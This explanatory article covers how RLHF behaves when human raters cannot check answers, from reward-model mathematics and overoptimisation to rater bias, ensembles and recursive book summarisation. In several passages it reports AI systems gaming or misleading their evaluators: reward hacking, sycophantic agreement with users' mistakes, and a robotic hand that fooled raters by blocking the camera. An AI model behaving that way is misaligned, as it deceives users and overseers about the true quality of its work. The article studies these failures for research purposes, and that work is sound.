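# Reinforcement learning from human feedback when people cannot reliably judge the output

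## How RLHF works and what it needs from human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare the system's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and further training pushes the system towards answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022, and other developers of leading language models have used it extensively since.

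RLHF addresses a problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a number called the reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces this number, and such rules tend to have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and others that collect intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. Nobody has a usable rule for "a helpful answer", but people can often recognise such an answer. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of recorded play.

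RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They do this less reliably when the answer is long, when its subject is outside their field, or when they don't have enough time to check it.

### The training pipeline

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the words "the president of the united states in 2006 was", a base model may supply the name and then continue with unrelated text from web pages. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of questions with good answers (about 10,000 in the InstructGPT recipe) until it answers without adding unrelated text. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model being trained.

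The next step is to collect preference comparisons. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person paid to judge model outputs, marks which is better. Some interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer one answer on an eight-point scale, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

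Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered so that it outputs one number, a score, for any answer to any prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean that raters should prefer A half the time. A lead of 1 means they should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives a high probability to the choices raters made. If a share p of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), so the gap depends on how many raters prefer A, not on how much better A is.

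Last comes policy optimisation. The policy answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read any of them. With nothing to restrain it, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

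average learned reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began, even when drifting further could increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average, over answers y drawn from π, of r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator becomes a proper probability distribution once a constant, Z, scales it to sum to one. The average is then a KL divergence between π and that distribution,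 plus a term that π can't affect, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum only when the two distributions coincide. Hence the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The ideal result of RLHF is the starting policy with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. The normalizing constant Z cancels when comparing any two answers, so the odds of A against B change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

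Developers once trained models almost entirely on human preferences, but now combine them with other kinds of feedback. According to Lambert (2026), human preferences now mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify, while developers also use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and comparisons and rubric scores (marks against a list of criteria) from other models. A comparison costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model, yet leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

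### What a rating measures

True quality, rated quality and learned reward are different quantities. True quality is how good an answer is, such as whether its facts are right, its code runs or its advice would help. Rated quality is how good a rater says the answer is. Learned reward is the reward model's prediction of what a rater would say, and it is the quantity that policy optimisation raises.

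Reward hacking, in which learned reward rises but true quality doesn't, can happen in two ways. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Any rater would reject such an answer, so new human ratings expose the fault and help repair it. He also mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more useful. If raters also like these answers, learned reward matches rated quality, but both are wrong about true quality, and more ratings of the same kind won't reveal the error.

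Raters are unlikely to misjudge some properties of a reply. They can judge tone as well as anyone, for example, because a reply is curt if most readers find it curt. The worry is about properties that aren't apparent from reading the reply, most obviously correctness.

It also matters who gives the ratings. Most of the data for well-known models comes from professional workforces, often hired through vendors and working from detailed written instructions; Lambert treats a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. Other feedback comes from people using the product, who click a thumbs-up, choose between two answers shown side by side, or signal displeasure indirectly by asking for another answer or closing the tab. Unlike paid raters, who judge answers to other people's questions, users need the answer and may later find out whether it worked. But they usually click long before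 then, and often asked because they didn't know the answer. RLHF commonly uses the judgement of paid raters in a controlled setting as a stand-in for what users want. This assumes that the two match, as well as that either group can judge the output.

### Why answers that are hard to check cause trouble

The argument that RLHF goes wrong on such answers has four steps:

1. Checking an answer costs more the longer it is and the less familiar its subject.
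2. Raters who can't afford the checking fall back on surface cues, such as length, layout and a confident tone.
3. The reward model learns those cues, because they predict the ratings.
4. Policy optimisation amplifies them.

None of these looks far-fetched, but they don't all rest on the same kind of support.

Long answers and answers on unfamiliar subjects take more time to check. A rater who spends three minutes on each claim needs two hours to check a report with forty factual claims. Checking only a sample of the claims is faster, but a single wrong line can ruin a proof or a program, and the sample may miss it. A rater without legal training has to learn what counts as a mistake in a legal memo before checking one.

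Judging an output is easier than producing one, which is a good argument for RLHF and probably explains a good deal of its success. Lambert offers this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well, and Kaufmann and colleagues count it as an advantage of feedback over demonstrations that the evaluator needn't be near-optimal at the task. But the argument is only about relative difficulty. Finding the flaw in a proof may be far easier than finding the proof and still take longer than the ten minutes a rater has.

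Lambert lists several biases toward surface cues that are common in preference data, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs. The opening words of an answer can also count for more than they should. The list doesn't show that lack of time causes these biases. Raters might prefer long answers with headings even if they had plenty of time. The pattern is enough for the argument whatever its cause, but the cause matters for the remedy, because giving raters more time helps only if they were short of it.

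Raters can reasonably use cues such as length, since careful answers are often longer than careless ones. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem as one of behaviours that earn reward because they usually accompany the true objective, though they have no value of their own. Such a cue can help raters until training teaches the model to produce it without the quality it used to indicate.

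A reward model can pick up a surface cue, such as headings, rather than the substance of an answer because the cue has many more training examples behind it. The model has to score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so it relies on patterns in the comparisons raters have already made. A liking for headings shows up in comparisons on every subject, whereas knowing which drug interactions are dangerous helps predict the raters' choice on only a handful of prompts, and only where the raters knew it too.

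Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as suggesting a wrong answer or challenging a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The mistaken answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rate could be different in ordinary use, because the model that wrote the answers was instructed to agree or to correct.

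In the same experiment, Shapira and colleagues had a policy write N answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-N, optimises against the reward model without retraining the policy. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts where the average score favoured agreeing and less common where it favoured correcting the mistake. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever the reward favours, whether truth or flattery. Taken far enough, it can also lower the true quality of answers while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

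### Random and systematic error

RLHF works reasonably well even though raters often make mistakes. Whether those mistakes do damage depends less on how many there are than on whether they are biased in the same direction.

Suppose a prompt asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the policy can give only two answers, one right and one wrong. The policy initially gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and β is 0.1.

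Suppose first that the raters know little and that each independently picks the right answer 60% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the right answer. Errors of this kind make the gap smaller but don't change which answer it favours. The majority of a panel of 41 such raters is right about 90% of the time, and a larger panel does better still. Optimisation then amplifies the raters' preference. Dividing the gap by 0.1 and taking the exponential is the same as raising the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power, so the odds of the right answer rise about 58-fold. The wrong answer falls from 10% of answers to about 0.2%.

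If the wrong answer is the more polished one, with headings and an assured tone, and 65% of raters prefer it for that reason, the reward gap is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 in favour of the wrong answer. Adding raters doesn't help, because a majority of a 41-person panel prefers the wrong answer about 98% of the time. Optimisation then raises the odds that the policy gives the wrong answer about 490-fold, from 1:9 to about 54:1, which takes its probability from 10% to about 98%.

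Even a much smaller shift in preferences matters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider a workforce in which only some raters share a bias. If a fifth of the ratings come from people whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap moves by 0.12. They hypothesize that stress shifts raters' preferences, though they claim no direct evidence for this. The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shared bias, and the table applies it to the two medicines.

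| How raters split | Reward gap | Wrong answer after training, β = 1 | Wrong answer after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer the right answer | 0.41 towards right | 7% | 0.2% |
| 53% prefer the wrong answer | 0.12 towards wrong | 11% | 27% |
| 65% prefer the wrong answer | 0.62 towards wrong | 17% | 98% |

The wrong answer starts at 10% in every row. A strong penalty for drifting limits both the damage in the bottom row and the improvement in the top row, and a developer can't tell from the ratings which row a given prompt belongs to.

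The happier case depends heavily on raters being independent, but they often share a vendor, a region and a set of instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how much this can reduce the effective number of independent raters. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and 0.1 is only an illustration. Clustering makes an estimate less precise but does not change any bias the raters share.

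Having 41 raters compare one pair is also expensive, at one to ten dollars per comparison. In practice, much of the averaging happens in the reward model, which fits one set of scores to comparisons on thousands of different prompts. The fitting tends to average out individual raters' mistakes while keeping the judgments and biases they share.

The 98% figure assumes that only two answers exist, the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and optimisation reaches the ideal policy, so it is not a forecast. A real policy can choose from countless answers, including polished correct ones that could beat both answers in the example. Shapira and colleagues similarly assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation in their theory, and they accept that limited data and imperfect training could change the effects it predicts.

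They also identify conditions that should reduce the problem. One is a starting policy that is already sure of the right answer, which in their view almost eliminates the amplification. That seems too optimistic when the penalty is weak. In the example above, a wrong answer that the policy gave once in a thousand times would still rise to about one in three. The weight that Bradley–Terry scores give to strong agreement among raters is more promising. Under light optimisation, the average log-odds over all pairs of a mistaken and a correct answer determines whether mistakes become more or less common, so a few lopsided defeats for mistaken answers can outweigh many narrow wins. A pair in which 99% of raters reject the mistake has log-odds of 4.6, enough to cancel eleven pairs in which 60% accept it. Errors that nearly every rater catches can therefore lower the scores of similar answers, provided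 that the reward model detects the similarity.

How much this matters depends on whether the errors in human ratings are mostly noise, which averages out as more ratings are collected, or bias, which does not. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and that preference data from models is the reverse. But the same book warns of biases towards length, formatting and agreement, so the rule is better read as a comparison between human and model labels than as a claim that human labels have little bias. The rule is also least likely to hold for answers that raters can't check. If some raters know the subject, their knowledge pulls the average towards the truth, but if none do, their ratings may have nothing in common except a preference for polished answers.

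## The open problems listed in the 2023 survey, and where they stand

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is the standard list of what can go wrong with RLHF. It sorts 23 problems by where they arise: ten in the human feedback, five in the reward model, six in the policy, and two in training a reward model and a policy together.

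The survey also labels thirteen of the problems tractable and the other ten fundamental. Better methods could reasonably solve a tractable problem within RLHF. They might ease a fundamental problem, but solving it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, so developers have to avoid it or compensate with other safeguards. Casper and colleagues admit that the distinction is soft and call five of their labels marginal.

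### Problems with raters' judgement

Raters make simple mistakes when they lack time, attention or care. Developers often pay them per example, which encourages them to rush, and some raters use a chatbot to do the work. Different raters can also make the same mistakes. For instance, people asked to pick answers that satisfy certain constraints may come to prefer evasive ones. The survey calls this problem tractable because better working conditions and quality control would reduce it.

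Raters may also lack information that the policy has. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand's attempts to grasp an object in three dimensions, but they saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked to them like reaching for it. This problem is also tractable, according to the survey, since developers can show raters everything the policy observes, though making it understandable may be hard.

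Casper and colleagues classify the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as a fundamental problem. They cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. They argue that because human intelligence is limited, people can't be expected to evaluate superhuman models properly on complex tasks. They also consider it a fundamental problem that raters can be misled, because a policy can exploit the gap between rated and true quality.

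The fifth problem is the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, which is fundamental because budgets are finite. Long conversations cost more to judge, so developers either collect fewer of them or accept worse ratings. Cheap forms of feedback also discard information. In an example from the survey, raters always value type A answers at 1, but value type B answers at 10 when they notice their merit and at 0 when they don't. If raters miss the merit 60% of the time, B has a higher average value, at 4, but they still prefer A in 60% of comparisons.

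The reasons for these labels are not entirely consistent. Casper and colleagues class simple mistakes as tractable, even though they concede that human mistakes "can never fully be overcome". Yet they class the problem of misled raters as fundamental because human fallibility can't be fully overcome. Remedies for the tractable problems also run into the cost trade-off, since giving raters more time costs money and showing them everything a software agent did may mean hours of reading. Casper and colleagues also note that a rater short of time can be in the same position as one who never had the information.

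The survey's entry on hard tasks mixes two kinds of error. Raters would miss some errors however long they looked, which supports labeling the problem fundamental. They could find others through extensive research, but no developer will pay for it, so those errors are another instance of the cost problem.

Whether a problem is fundamental also depends on what counts as RLHF. The survey defines RLHF as any method that combines human feedback, a reward model and policy optimisation. A rater who uses an AI assistant to find mistakes is still giving human feedback, so if the assistant works, an improvement within RLHF has solved a problem the survey calls fundamental. Casper and colleagues would probably reply that somebody then has to make sure the assistant is trustworthy, which they call a bootstrapping problem. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't put the method outside RLHF.

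A more useful test for developers is whether giving raters more time reduces an error. It reduces errors caused by haste, but errors caused by ignorance may need a different rater or a tool. This distinction matters even for evaluating the reward model, which the survey calls tractable. Developers usually train a policy against the reward model and ask people to judge the results, but this won't expose errors that raters share.

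### Why reward models fail on unfamiliar answers

A reward model trained on correct ratings can still misgeneralise, meaning that it badly scores answers unlike any in its training data. This can happen because many scoring rules fit the same comparisons but disagree about such answers. In the survey, Casper and colleagues call the problem fundamental because no finite sample can represent an unlimited range of answers. That limit applies to all machine learning, though, and they accept that better sampling can and should reduce the problem in practice.

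Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that the training data only loosely determines a reward model's scores. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models on the same data. The models differed only in their random seeds, five for pretraining (the initial training on general text) and five for fine-tuning on the task. Their accuracy on familiar kinds of examples was almost identical. The largest models averaged 71.4% on one summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

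When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both a summarisation task and a dialogue task. This alone is weak evidence that the models differ much, since several answers may be nearly tied. The stronger evidence is that the answers one model ranked highest got significantly lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement among them.

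Researchers usually summarise a reward model by its accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50%. This measure treats the raters' labels as correct, so a reward model that reproduces their mistakes can have excellent accuracy.

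*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes three ways a reward model's inputs can differ from its training data: the answers come from a model with a different style, the questions differ in difficulty or wording, or the questions come from a new domain. It concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly. In one experiment it cites, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% after researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. That drop removes about three-tenths of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The problem may be worse during optimisation, which favours the unfamiliar answers that the reward model overrates.

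A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests whether reward models can follow people's varied preferences about style when correctness is held fixed. The best of 24 models ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer from a larger set 49.27% of the time. Results were worse on reasoning questions, probably because proofs and code leave less room for differences in style. Neither the benchmark score nor the random-word experiment shows how well a reward model trained on everyday chat would judge a legal memo or a proof. Developers would most want that measurement, because raters are least able to provide a backup check on those answers.

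### How optimisation turns errors into losses

The damage from misgeneralisation grows with optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how fast in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required a great many ratings, so they replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against those models and tracked the gold score.

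As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fits the curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The coefficient α determines how much the policy gains per unit of distance, and β how quickly those gains erode. Gao and colleagues link α to noise in the learned reward, because selecting for high scores partly selects answers that scored well by chance. They attribute β mostly to answers moving away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may tend to be better within that data but not outside it.

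The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance to the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Small changes in β greatly affect the position and height of the peak. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak gain to 3.1 and moves it to a divergence of 106. In the experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so their advantage came from delaying the decline.

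Adding a KL penalty to the training objective barely changed the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Fresh ratings look more promising. Developers can collect comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, splitting a distance d into k rounds gives a total gain of k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which is βd log k more than the gain from a single round. However, Casper and colleagues warn that some errors can become harder to correct, because features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data and features it underrates disappear.

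More ordinary ratings also help, but with steeply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The model assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, so the best of m answers improves only in proportion to √(log m), and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers.

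Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, though log M fitted almost as well. Ignoring the fitted constants, the square-root law implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, gives about 40% more improvement. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The researchers collected no human ratings and trained no policies. They selected and reweighted sampled answers instead.

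The experiments with gold models all treat the labels as the truth, which is a serious limitation when people can't check the answers. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is not capturing the mismatch between labels and what people want, as when raters choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. The gold score therefore corresponds to rated quality. True quality could peak much earlier, or never rise at all, and the gold score's curve would look the same.

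### What ensembles fix

If reward models trained on the same data make different mistakes, a developer can train several, called an ensemble, and distrust any answer on which they disagree. The developer can score an answer using the models' average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for variance.

Suppose four reward models correctly score a bad answer 0 and a fifth mistakenly scores it 4. The average is 0.8, the lowest score is 0, and the average minus half the variance is about −0.5. The two cautious rules keep the mistake from raising the answer's score. But if all five models mistakenly score the answer 2, all three rules return 2.

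Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in a setup like Gao and colleagues' and reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With five reward models and best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, while plain averaging did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

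Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion using human-annotated data. Their ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds, but some faults remained. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. Summarisers became too wordy when trained for quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy. All the members made the errors that led to these faults, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

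The two results are compatible. Coste and colleagues added random noise to the labels, so their reward models had no shared systematic bias to learn. Human ratings may well contain such a bias, in which case every reward model in the ensemble is trained on it. Ensembles are therefore good at reducing errors that arise by chance in training a reward model, but poor at correcting for raters who consistently prefer polished answers that are wrong.

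Another obstacle is that training several models from scratch takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, including one shared model with several scoring heads and averaging the parameters of several models. Sharing a pretrained model reduces the compute needed to train ensemble members, but it also tends to make them err in the same ways.

### Remedies and disclosure since 2023

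Casper and colleagues recommend using several safeguards that fail in different ways, because they expect no single one to be enough. They also list ten ways to change or replace parts of RLHF. The proposals relevant to raters' judgement are to let AI tools help produce feedback, collect feedback on parts of an answer, supervise the steps of a solution, and derive rewards from written specifications.

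Developers have adopted AI feedback and written specifications, often in the form of rubrics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists rubrics, language-model judges and learned reward models as the main ways to score answers to problems that have no exact solution. The 2023 survey raised doubts about relying on AI feedback, citing experiments in which people disagreed with it up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. Yang and colleagues are also wary, because they expect correlated errors and reward hacking to become more of a risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

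The survey also suggested replacing reinforcement learning with supervised methods, some of which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. These direct methods still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation also fits them when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. It also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the starting policy, relied more on simple features such as length.

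The survey's ten proposals don't include one of the biggest changes since 2023, which is that developers now train models in mathematics and code with verifiable rewards. These rewards come from checking an answer against a known solution or running a program's tests. The problem the survey described has become harder for creative writing, open-ended questions and many long tasks for software agents, which have no such check. Yang and colleagues observe that human evaluation becomes more expensive as the models' reasoning and interactions grow longer.

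Casper and colleagues also asked companies that use RLHF in high-stakes applications to disclose eleven kinds of information to the public or to auditors:

- On human feedback: the pretraining process and data, how the company chose and trained raters, how it selected examples, what type of feedback it collected, and how it checked quality and consistency between raters.
- On the reward model: the loss function and treatment of disagreement, and the results of evaluations.
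- On the policy: the results of evaluations, including tests for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people.
- On wider safety: audits, expected risks, and plans for monitoring and correcting failures.

Some of this was public before the survey appeared. OpenAI had reported that about half of its InstructGPT raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and published studies had given agreement rates of 63–77% among raters or between raters and researchers. It is unclear how much of the list companies have adopted since. The lack of measured correlation among RLHF raters suggests that reporting on consistency is still limited. But the survey allowed private disclosure to auditors, so a lack of public figures doesn't prove that a company has disclosed nothing.

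The list also has a gap for answers that are hard to check. A company could complete all eleven items without reporting its raters' false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accept as right. The list includes consistency between raters, but raters can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

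## Book summaries: splitting a long judgement into short ones

Raters who don't have time to check a long output may still be able to check small pieces of the work behind it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, using ratings from people who hadn't read the books. They were interested in scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise models on tasks they could not judge unaided. Novels are a convenient test case because anyone who has read the book can judge a summary of it, but reading the book for every label would take far too long.

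### Building a summary from smaller summaries

A fixed program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words (a token is a word or part of one). The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, the model summarises the joined text, and the process repeats until a single summary covers the whole book.

The result is a tree of summarising tasks, called nodes. An average book had about 200 nodes at the bottom, where the model summarised the book's own text, and about 20 on the level above. The tree usually had two more levels above those. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many summaries of earlier text as would fit. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a whole book.

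Training follows the usual RLHF pipeline, one node at a time. Raters first write example summaries for a sample of nodes and later compare pairs of summaries written by the model. The same model writes the summaries at every level.

At a bottom node, a rater sees about a page of the book, some earlier summaries and the candidate summaries. Higher up, the rater sees joined summaries instead of the page. The rater considers accuracy, coverage and coherence, and at higher levels also whether the summary describes the larger arcs of the story. Wu and colleagues told raters to judge how well each summary used its length, so that they wouldn't prefer longer ones just for containing more.

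They also told raters to judge a summary only against the text the model had been given, so raters high in the tree never consult the book. This saves raters time, but it is also the method's main weakness.

### What a label costs

The times that Wu and colleagues recorded allow a direct comparison.

| Task | Reading | Writing or judging | Total per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a summary of a whole book | over 12 hours | over 1 hour | over 13 hours |
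| Write a summary of one passage | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries of one passage | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4 minutes |

Thirteen hours is 120 times as long as it takes to write a summary of one passage. Over all levels of the tree, writing a summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes, which lowers the ratio to between 52 and 78. The saving is larger for comparisons, because twelve hours of reading alone is 180 times the four minutes that a comparison takes at the bottom of the tree. Raters who compared three pairs for each passage averaged 1.8 minutes per comparison.

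A rater could also read a book once and use that reading for many labels, which would narrow the gap. But the rater would have to make 288 comparisons on the same book to bring the reading time down to 2.5 minutes per comparison, and the resulting data would cover very few books. Wu and colleagues estimate that the time they spent on about 100,000 labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

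Splitting saves time only if people label just a sample of the nodes. Comparing summaries at all 200 bottom nodes of one book would take about 800 minutes (13 hours), more than the 12 hours needed to read it. Splitting therefore reduces the time people spend training a summariser, but verifying a whole summary still takes a long time. A reader who doubts a particular statement can follow it down the tree to the original passage.

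### How good the summaries were

For the final test, Wu and colleagues paid raters to read 40 of the most popular books of 2020, all too recent to be in the model's training data. Two raters were assigned to each book, for a total of about 960 hours of reading. Each rater wrote a summary, then scored the models' summaries and the other rater's from 1 to 7. The two raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better.

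The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but their average was much higher. The model often produced a list of events instead of a story. It confused characters, and one of its summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Some versions of the model were trained only on the "first subtree" of each book, yet they summarised whole books about as well as versions trained on the full tree. The first subtree consists of the opening 10 to 13 passages and the one node that combines them. It covers about 6% of an average book and includes nothing from the upper two levels of the tree.

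That could mean that summarising is much the same skill at every level, or that the training at higher levels was poor. There is some evidence for the second explanation. The last full-tree version of the large model was noticeably worse than the previous one, and Wu and colleagues couldn't explain why or rule out a bug. They also found that raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Labels were therefore noisier at the upper levels, where the task requires understanding the book as a whole.

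### Errors that no single node reveals

Raters can't detect some errors by reading only the passage being summarized. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model, working only from the passage, summarized this as a marriage proposal. A rater who read only the same passage could easily approve that summary.

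Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing detail leaves nothing to trace. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. A resentment that is a main theme of the book may build up through dozens of remarks, each too minor to include in a summary of its own passage. In both cases the model can do well at every node and still leave out something central to the book. Training doesn't correct this, because Wu and colleagues rewarded each node separately. Dropping a clue at the bottom of the tree doesn't lower the model's reward at that node, however much it damages the final summary.

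Ordinary omissions also compound. If each level kept nine in ten of the important details it received, a rater at any one node would see a decent summary, but only 66% of the details would remain after four levels. That rate is invented, but whole-book summaries did score significantly lower than the summaries at any individual level.

For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked readers of recent novels to write pairs of claims about them, one true and one false. Other readers examined 121 of the pairs to see how much of the book was needed to tell which claim was true. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs and a longer passage for 39.7%. The remaining 47.9% required reasoning over the whole book, which is a sizeable share to lose if judges see only one passage at a time. The readers wrote these claims to challenge models, however, so the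 errors in real summaries may divide differently.

Many tasks lack natural parts like those of a novel, whose order suggests where to cut. For instance, a program's security may depend on how two harmless-looking functions interact, and a rater who checks them separately will pass both. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to divide a task instead of relying on a fixed rule, but they didn't test this. They also describe the question of which tasks can be divided at all as an open problem.

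They would also have preferred to let raters look up the original text and use the lower-level summaries only as an aid. That would address the errors that pass from one level to the next, but labelling would be slower. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried something similar with the model, giving it passages from the source when it merged summaries. With Llama 3.1 models, this improved scores on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. However, the scores came from automatic metrics, some of which compare a summary with the source text and so favour summaries built from source passages.

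### Judgements by people who had read the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so that they would not have to read books just to judge the summaries. Five models summarised 26 books by merging smaller summaries, and GPT-4 split the results into 3,158 claims for the readers to judge. The readers rated 91% of claims from Claude 3 Opus as faithful to the book, 78% from both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% from Mixtral.

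Claude 3 Opus's summaries contained about 23 claims each, so a 91% faithfulness rate means that about two claims per summary weren't fully faithful. Most of these were partly right, and there was about one outright false claim for every two summaries. Half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed, across all the models, took indirect reasoning to refute. The claim scores understate omissions, since a summary can leave out a key event without saying anything false. Readers complained of missing information in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65–85% of the other models'.

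Readers who had already read the book took about 11 hours to assess five summaries of it, partly because they had to find supporting quotations. Judges still need to know the source when a summary is broken into claims. In *LongEval* (2023), nearly all annotators said they had to read the entire source document before judging parts of a long summary.

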